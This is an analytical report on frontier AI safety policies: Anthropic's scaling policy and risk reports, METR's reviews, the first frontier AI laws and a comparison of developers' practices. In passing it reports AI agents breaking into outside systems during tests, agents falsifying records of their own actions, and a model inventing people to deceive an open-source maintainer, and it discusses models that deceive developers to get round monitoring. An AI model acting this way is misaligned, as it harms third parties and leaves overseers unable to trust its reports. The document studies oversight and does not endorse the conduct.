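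Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much automation a doubling would imply. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra used a range of two to three times for algorithmic progress, which requires four to nine times as much labour, and raised this to around ten because good ideas get harder to find. The estimate is very uncertain, but it shows that a company's researchers could be several times as productive without the company crossing the threshold.

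### Honest findings or binding consequences

Karnofsky defended version 3 partly by arguing that the old promise to pause biased the evidence. When a finding would force a company to pause, its staff face pressure not to reach it. They have to decide which tests count, how much elicitation is enough and what rate of progress to expect, and a slight preference in each decision can change the result even if nobody lies. If a finding has weaker consequences, staff may report it more honestly.

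Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account. On February 10, the company determined that the model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. It published a sabotage report anyway, which shows another way to relieve the pressure, by taking the precaution before anyone has to settle the finding.

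Version 3 replaced the old policy two weeks later. Critics could reasonably see this as Anthropic changing its promise just as the promise was becoming inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected to the broken promises and to the discretion that replaced them. He thought the new text left "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Anthropic promises to make a good argument, he wrote, but "They decide what is a good argument." He did see some value in what remained, and considered the most important commitments to be the regular risk reports, the roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could veto a major advance. GovAI was more positive about the gain in transparency, but noted that the company still reports on itself.

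An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company admits 40% of true crossings under a binding promise to pause and 90% under a weaker policy. Under either policy, it never reports a crossing that has not happened. If the company reports no crossing, the chance that one has happened is still 37.5% under the binding promise (0.30 / 0.80), but about 9% under the weaker policy (0.05 / 0.55). In this example, a regulator learns much more from the company's reports under the weaker policy.

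But out of 100 true crossings, the binding promise leads to 40 pauses. The weaker policy leads to 90 admissions, and to do as well, the company must then choose to pause, or do something equally effective, in at least 44% of those cases. Nobody has good estimates of these percentages. Mowshowitz expects little from promises of this kind, while Karnofsky hopes that candour will lead to better rules for everyone.

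The trade-off would be less severe if the company that faces the consequences did not also decide whether its model had crossed a threshold. If an outside body decided instead, the consequences could be binding without giving the assessor a reason to avoid triggering them. Anthropic recommends something close to this in the policy, with third parties judging every frontier developer's safety arguments. The company would still control most of the evidence, so the outside body would need a right to see it.

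### Two reports and their corrections

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR had disagreed less directly with the 2025 sabotage report, whose conclusion it accepted.

The second report, published in mid-August, was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but was noticeably less confident than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

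The August report also corrected the February one. For eleven months, the platforms on which contractors give feedback to Anthropic's models had run without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The gap covered 133 million conversations, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and was still open when the February report appeared. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk. It now rates the February risk as "low" rather than the "very low" it originally published, and thinks there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

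Anthropic's downgrade of its own earlier report is the best evidence so far that the format can produce candid findings, since a company that only wanted to look safe had little reason to do it. Still, Anthropic says the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk partly because most of the conversations were short. That reasoning, like the similar reasoning in its 2025 safeguards report, holds only if an attacker needs prolonged help.

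In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low risk rating therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment, and the company lists models' awareness of being tested among the things it may have underestimated. The chapter includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is a poor substitute for an outside opinion because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

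### Before and after the July incidents

The higher misalignment rating is weaker evidence of how Anthropic responded to the July incidents than the dates suggest, because the August report covers models and activities only up to July 15, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins later that month. Under the July amendment, the period a report covers may end as much as 30 days before publication. Anthropic may include later events but does not guarantee that it has covered them all. It wanted to make the reports more thorough without last-minute rewriting. As a result, a reader in August could not assume that the report fully covered the most important safety news of the summer.

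The incidents cast doubt on a claim in Anthropic's roadmap. Describing its capabilities on February 22, Anthropic wrote that its alignment assessments and monitoring were sufficient to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. One of its models had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, having missed it in a July search that found three other break-ins. The January break-in was not a catastrophe, and monitoring outside partners' tests is different from monitoring internal work, but Anthropic had not noticed the break-in when it judged its monitoring sufficient.

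### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR published two reviews of parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected better terms for later work because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

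The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on November 5 and drew on much more evidence. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its automated-research threshold by then. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

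METR had access to training data on unreleased models, internal forecasts and staff interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The range extends well above and below the threshold, so the evidence was not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. Adding recent internal models, whose results outsiders cannot see, to the public ones raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

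METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep competitors from using the evidence to speed up their own work, which is a serious concern when the subject is how to accelerate AI research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore learn that a well-informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but not most of the reasons.

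None of these reviews seems to have been required, because Anthropic had not yet found that any model had crossed the threshold and the trust had not asked for a review. They also did not follow the policy's terms for a full review. They came out 67 and 83 days after the August report, compared with the 30 days Anthropic would request, and Anthropic could cut any nonpublic information from the review of automated research. Companies in a voluntary trial deserve some credit for inviting criticism they could have avoided, but a law that relied on such reviews would need to set a firm deadline and limit the company's right to edit.

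### The roadmap, graded by its author

The roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic promises to report whether it met them and to try not to make goals easier just because it cannot meet them. It publishes its grades in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

| Goal | Target in 2026, unless stated | Outcome |
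|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data | April 1 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three experimental security projects | April 1 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | May 15, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | September 30 | Prototype built |
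| Publish policy proposals | July 1 | Fulfilled by July 8 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | October 1 | Retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks better than the public bounty does | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6 |

The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success because Anthropic had said in February what it would compare. Its automated system and the bounty's human participants tried the same eight questions on three generations of filters, giving 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result is also a warning because attackers may build similar systems.

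Anthropic judged itself more generously on its goal for the constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. The company kept the document up to date and used it in its assessments, but it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks on a sample of training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. That may be a good reason to stop, but the deadline had passed with part of the work undone, and an outside grader would probably have marked the goal "partly missed" instead of "retired".

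Postponing the security plan is easier to defend. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic set a later date, explained that it was prioritizing broader security improvements, and left the original goal in the public archive. Anyone can compare the versions, which outsiders can't do with most companies' internal plans.

Anthropic also attached a level of confidence to many goals. It was "highly confident" about the data study and the start of the security projects, and it completed both more or less on time. It had "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak goal, which it completed early, and in the training checks, which it later abandoned. These statements are nearly registered forecasts, but nobody can score them without numbers. If Anthropic had given the training checks a 60% chance, for example, counting them as a failure would give a Brier score of 0.36, and the company would have had to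 define success beforehand.

### Crossing the threshold in November

The roadmap included a forecast that outsiders can check. Anthropic thought it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. On November 10, 2026, it disclosed that it had crossed this threshold. At the last update in October, it had not marked two of the goals meant to prepare for this as complete, automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its own AI development. Neither was late, since both were due by January 2027, but Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier than it had forecast.

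Anthropic announced the threshold crossing in an amendment to its prospectus, the document it filed to sell shares. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's progress.

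The policy does not handle that combination well. It requires a full external review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but a doubling in the rate of progress describes a company rather than a model. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has crossed the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027, and the simplest way to avoid the dispute would be for the trust to request a review.

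The disclosure gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Before current models had clearly shown the effect, Anthropic made a finding that might have forced it to stop under its old approach. But there are two other possible explanations. METR had published its review five days before, so silence would have been awkward. A company selling shares also risks lawsuits if it hides something important from investors, and that pressure towards candour has nothing to do with weak consequences. In August, when neither pressure applied, Anthropic's judgement had been more favourable to itself than METR's. That could have been an honest error, given how wide METR's range still was in November.

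Anthropic's next step bears on how often a voluntary policy leads to action. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay behind the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic was apparently willing, and its remaining promises to delay probably did not apply, since OpenAI was too close behind for Anthropic to be sure of a lead and no one had shown that every competitor had contained the risk.

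A pause in general release mainly reduces the danger from customers and from anyone who misuses their access. But the automated-research threshold exists because models can speed up the development of their successors inside the company without ever being sold.

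## What the first frontier AI laws took from voluntary policies

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. By then, governments had begun writing parts of frontier safety policies into law. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws. If the voluntary policies worked as a testbed, as their supporters had hoped, these four texts should reflect lessons from those policies.

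Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code as a way to meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the Code on severe risks and a statement by the independent experts who chaired the drafting. They assumed that this part would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

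The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety policy and comply with it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

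The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same model but adds a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also takes effect in January 2027, but companies do not have to publish a policy or hire an auditor until 2028 (the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

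| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Estimate of when a model will pass the next risk tier | None | None | None |
| Evaluation standards | Detailed rules, but no common test | Company describes its own methods | Company describes its own methods "in detail" | Company describes its own methods; yearly audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
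| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Near misses | Can trigger a review of the company's policy or risk assessment | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Same as California |
| Public information on incidents | None required | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary, the first by January 2029 |
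| Safety justification | Detailed argument to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public summary of risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report |

All three states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Forecasts in the EU Code

A company that signs the Code must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A risk tier is the Code's equivalent of a capability threshold. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts it made with other companies.

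The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its policy within five business days of approving it, and any update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed. If the company revised a bad forecast, the AI Office would still have the original, so a forecast in the policy is close to a registered one.

The Code requires risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. If five to 15 companies each gave one forecast per danger, the AI Office would have 20 to 60 forecasts.

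But the Code does not require anyone to score these forecasts. A range such as "one to five years", with no probability attached, would be almost impossible to score. Each company would also supply only about four forecasts a year, so collecting 20 from one developer would take about five years. The Code does give companies a reason to score the forecasts, since their safety margins must account for how accurate similar risk assessments have been. The AI Office may not have had the staff for this when the Code came out. In their statement, the chairs complained that nobody at the Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and they asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

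Outsiders may never see the estimates. The Code requires companies to publish a summary of their policy only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. OpenAI's published framework for complying with the European rules contains no estimates, and outsiders cannot check whether the AI Office has a fuller version.

### Evaluation standards

The EU Code has by far the most detailed rules on testing. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers the company is worried about, and they must give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. It also generally requires qualified outside testers, but a company that searches properly and finds none can go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

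The company must then tell the AI Office how it ran and scored the tests, how it brought out the model's abilities and how the results compare with human baselines. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the setup alone can change a score substantially, this information could at least let an official work out whether two companies' scores were comparable.

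However, the Code does not create a common measure, because it does not specify any test that every company must run. Each company also defines its own risk tiers, as it did under the voluntary policies.

The state laws require much less. Large developers must describe how they set and assess their thresholds, how they use outside assessors, and how they incorporate recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices". None of the three laws sets a minimum level of elicitation. Illinois requires companies to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make the summaries easier to compare if the companies ran similar tests.

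### Which incidents count

The EU reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. As in aviation, the company reports the facts first and the cause later. After the first report, it must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

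Under the Code, a near miss can require a company to reassess its policy or update its risk assessment, even if the near miss involved a similar model from another developer. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but if a serious incident occurs, they must also report any related pattern they have noticed, which may include data on near misses.

California's definition is much narrower. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

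- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

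Only the last of these can include a near miss, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this leaves out. There were no reports of injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the fourth heading could have required OpenAI to report it. The break-in might qualify because some agents falsified records of what they had done, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project probably falls outside the definition, because the model invented people to deceive the project's maintainer, not Anthropic.

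The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. OpenAI traced it to its own agents by July 20, so it would have had until July 25 to report it. It announced its involvement on July 21, before that deadline. The Code's follow-up requirements would have added more, because OpenAI would have had to explain the chain of events and the root cause to an official body, including matters outside the scope of METR's investigation. It is uncertain whether the Code covers a research prototype that a developer never intends to release.

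Shorter deadlines don't help with incidents a company fails to notice. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have started only then. The Code at least requires companies to look for incidents, for example by checking media reports and incident databases and giving outsiders a way to report problems.

California can also learn of dangers from employees. Its law protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. The protection applies even if no one has been hurt, so an engineer in such a role could report a near miss that the company had no duty to disclose.

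### How much companies must justify

The EU Code comes close to requiring a safety case. In a Model Report, the company must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and how large a safety margin remains. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this argument would no longer hold. For example, if the argument depended on nobody building better hacking tools for the model, the company would have to list the appearance of such tools as a condition and revise the report if they appeared.

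Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The Code also requires less work for a model that is no more capable than an earlier one and has no known differences that would make it riskier. This partly solves the speed problem Anthropic had with its sabotage report.

The AI Office receives the report by the day the model goes on sale, redacted only where national security law requires it. It can allow a company acting in good faith to send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Unlike Britain's nuclear regulator, the AI Office does not have to approve the report's argument, and it has little or no time to challenge it before release.

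In the three states, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, but it does not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The state laws are stricter than the Code about redactions in public documents, because they require the company to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years.

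Illinois's audit requirement goes further. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result, and can see the unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor who could see the unredacted documents might have noticed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, if the company's policy had promised filters there.

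That condition matters because, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out, the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of testing for biological risks and does 150, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does 10 hours. The first has broken its policy, but the second may well pass its audit. All three states can fine a company for breaking its own policy but not for writing a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less.

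### From voluntary policy to law

SB 53 was intended to implement the recommendations of the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). An earlier draft required companies to have "safety and security protocols". The final bill renamed these "frontier AI frameworks" and required them only of large developers.

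New York started with its own law, then replaced much of the text with California's while keeping several of its own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that, with Illinois following the same model, the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

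A shared standard is convenient for companies, but states learn less from it than they would by trying different rules. If California's definition of an incident is too narrow, New York and Illinois will miss the same events. All three laws use the same training compute threshold, so none would cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

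In Europe, the drafters worked through several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. Their text keeps the if-then structure of the early policies. A company sets risk tiers, plans safeguards for each, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

### What lawmakers knew about how the policies had performed

One of the findings at the start of SB 53 is the best evidence that legislators looked at how the policies had worked. The California Legislature observed that the major developers had already made writing and publishing these policies an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It concluded that reporting had to be compulsory and standardised. The New York State Senate used almost the same words.

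This lesson from the voluntary period concerns only reporting. California's findings do not mention a threshold that gave warning too late, a safeguard that failed, or a company whose policy worked better than another's. They do mention advances in model capabilities, so legislators had evidence about the danger. The EU Code's recitals, which set out its principles, don't discuss the policies' results either, and the Illinois act has no findings section.

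The companies and experts who commented on the Code probably brought some practical experience to it. Its rules on elicitation, access to models without safeguards, and time for testing address problems that evaluators had encountered. Rules this detailed would have been hard to write in 2023, when hardly anyone had run these tests before a release.

The evidence therefore supports the testbed claim fairly well on feasibility. Companies showed that they could write these policies, run tests and publish the results, and lawmakers built on that. There is much less support for the stronger hope that the trial would show which policies reduce risk, because the published reasons for the laws cite no evidence that any did. The voluntary policies had produced little such evidence for legislators to use.

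### Was Karnofsky right?

Karnofsky saw the lack of specific, ambitious safeguards in AI laws as part of a broader pattern in which lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet.

A California committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' disclosures. The advocacy group ARI goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

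The EU Code is a partial exception. It requires companies to protect their models' weights against a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also lists measures such as strong encryption and multi-factor authentication, though companies may substitute others that achieve the same aim. These requirements are specific but perhaps not very ambitious, since the Code does not explicitly require protection against hostile states. The Code also requires companies to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, which goes beyond anything in the state laws. But each company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them.

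METR's comparison of twelve policies offers a rough test of Karnofsky's pattern. Nearly all of them describe deployment safeguards and security for model weights, and California requires companies to describe both. Far fewer cover stopping conditions or elicitation, and neither is among California's ten required topics. The match is close, but the sample is small and METR made its count shortly after the law passed.

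Mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections do not fit this pattern, because they owe more to other industries and the governor's expert group than to companies' policies. The EU Code is again an exception, because it covers both stopping conditions and elicitation. It requires evaluations to meet the "state of the art," which it defines as going beyond "best practice," meaning what the companies themselves accept. Companies that improve their methods should therefore raise the standard for everyone.

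### Did the policies become a ceiling?

On a less favourable reading, the policies limited what lawmakers were willing to ask for. Once every large company has published a document it finds acceptable, a law requiring such a document meets little resistance, and anything stricter looks extreme.

The changes to SB 53 fit this reading. To satisfy opponents, its supporters dropped the independent audits, narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed the requirement that companies publish assessments of models used only internally. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. New York also cut its fines. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million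 for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

But the same changes might have happened without any voluntary policies. Trade groups had their own reasons to oppose audits and large fines, and the governor had vetoed a stronger bill the year before. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its experience with its own policy may have made that easier. Without the policies, California might have passed a stricter law or none at all, and there is no way to tell which from the legislative record.

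Illinois is the best evidence that voluntary policies don't cap what laws can require. California's draft would have started audits in 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53*. The Illinois General Assembly revived the idea and set the start two years sooner. Legislators can therefore add stronger checks to the common model, but so far they have been much less willing to decide what a company's policy should contain.

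As a result, a company can lower its own legal standard. In California it can weaken its policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI writes that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. If that continues, the legal requirements will weaken along with the voluntary commitments. METR had expected outsiders to demand higher standards, but California, New York and Illinois mostly let the companies set their own.

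### What the reporting has produced so far

The public can see little of what companies have reported under these rules. The European Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025), but the Code does not require anyone to publish the completed forms. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and Illinois may not publish its first summary until January 2029.

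California's first summary of incident reports may contain little. Most incidents count only if people get hurt or the damage is enormous, so the total could easily be zero, which would be about as uninformative as 20 releases without a disaster. Even a larger number would be hard to interpret, because the law does not require the state to publish how many tests or models the reports came from. The summary would be more useful if the state described how each safeguard failed, but that would make it harder to keep the companies anonymous.

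Confidential reports can still help the officials who receive them. An emergency agency that learned of the same failure at two companies could warn a third, as NASA does for airlines. But researchers and legislators in other states would have to rely on the agency's account of what it had learned.

### The US government's pre-release tests

The federal government may have better evidence than any of these laws will produce. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Within weeks, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions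 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, and ARI describes it similarly.

Under this arrangement, government testers could run the same dangerous-capability evaluations on several companies' models before release. Most public comparisons are possible only once a model is on sale. The government could also compare its results with each company's predictions or claims.

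By early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test result could show an attacker which model to use and how. That is a weaker reason to withhold how many models the government has tested, which risks it tests for, how long the tests take, or how often it has asked a company to change its plans. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes results for named models, including the number of attempts, without revealing the attacks.

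California's Department of Technology could use even those basic facts when it reviews the state's definitions in January, for instance to learn whether models below the 10²⁶ limit had worried federal testers. Developers would benefit too, because other companies cannot look up which test result, if any, led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. That withdrawal was a far stronger intervention than anything the three state laws authorise.

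## Which developers have adopted which proposals

California, New York and Illinois let each company decide most of what its frontier safety policy contains, so what a regulator can learn still depends largely on what each developer chooses to do. Those choices vary a great deal, and a comparison that doesn't distinguish promises from practices hides most of the variation.

### Four grades of adoption

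- Promised: the company has written that it will, or may, do something.
- Once: it has done it in public at least one time.
- Regular: it has done it repeatedly or follows a published schedule.
- Checkable: an outsider can test the result against something other than the company's word, such as a separate set of tests or the unredacted documents.

A single report can be checkable and a regular one may not be, so some entries in the table have two grades.

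The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their documents and incidents up to early December 2026. Those for the other companies rely mainly on two reviews: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose evidence ends on June 3, and the nonprofit SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026). "None found" means these reviews describe no public example. The company may still have one, especially if its practice has changed since June.

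| Developer | Registered forecasts | Common measures | Incident and near-miss reports | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Once | Regular, checkable | Regular, partly checkable | Regular, partly checkable |
| OpenAI | Once (2023) | Regular, checkable | Regular, partly checkable | None found |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Unclear | Once | Promised |
| Meta | None found | Unclear | Promised | None found |
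| xAI | None found | None found | Promised | None found |
| Microsoft | None found | None found | Promised | None found |
| Amazon | None found | None found | Promised | None found |
| Z.ai (China) | None found | None found | Legal duty only | None found |

Eight entries record something a company has clearly done, and seven of the eight belong to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Entries that are hard to grade

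Common measures are hard to grade because outsiders can apply them without the developer's help. Gray Swan does this with public models, as does the company Artificial Analysis, which on December 1 launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that tries common techniques for getting around refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The table therefore counts only what the developer contributes, usually early access or a version with its safeguards off. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) such help, although Anthropic released one model in September without submitting it. Google DeepMind has standing arrangements with outside testers, and Meta has expanded its outside testing, but the Future of Life Institute does not identify a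 test that those testers ran in the same way on a competitor's model.

For incidents, the grade depends on whether the report describes people misusing a model or the model itself misbehaving. The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI reports on misuse between February 2024 and February 2026, three from Anthropic in 2025 and one from Google in January 2025. They describe criminals, state-backed groups and propagandists who tried to misuse the companies' models. Detailed reports on the models' own misbehaviour mostly began in July 2026, and METR or AISI could compare the company's account with the transcripts for only a few of them.

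OpenAI does much more here than it has promised. In its answers to the institute's survey in spring 2026, the company said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident, although California's law by then required it to report some incidents. Other developers' promises go further than their practice. Meta promises to update a model's published safety report if the model is involved in a major incident. Amazon describes sharing threat patterns with other companies and government agencies, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November. xAI's policy says only that the company "may notify" law enforcement.

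The Frontier Model Forum's private channel can't be graded. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared the information their agreement covers, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of events they had shared.

Anthropic's entry for safety cases depends on counting its risk reports as safety cases. The reports meet most of the proposal's requirements because they contain an argument that outsiders can dispute, as METR has done. Google DeepMind's policy mentions safety cases but lets the company decide when one needs updating. OpenAI staff compile a report on planned safeguards for the internal advisory group. This report may well resemble a safety case, but the public sees only the system card.

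Anthropic's one forecast is the early-2027 date in its roadmap for automated research, which outsiders can't score because it came without a probability.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but has still not published a frontier safety policy. The French company Mistral also signed and has not published one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, Z.ai's two main Chinese competitors in the institute's review, neither signed the commitments nor published a policy.

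### What SaferAI scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve policies that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each policy from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 10% means the policy barely acknowledges the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 90% means it covers the practice excellently. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so companies can contest scores they think are too low.

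Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

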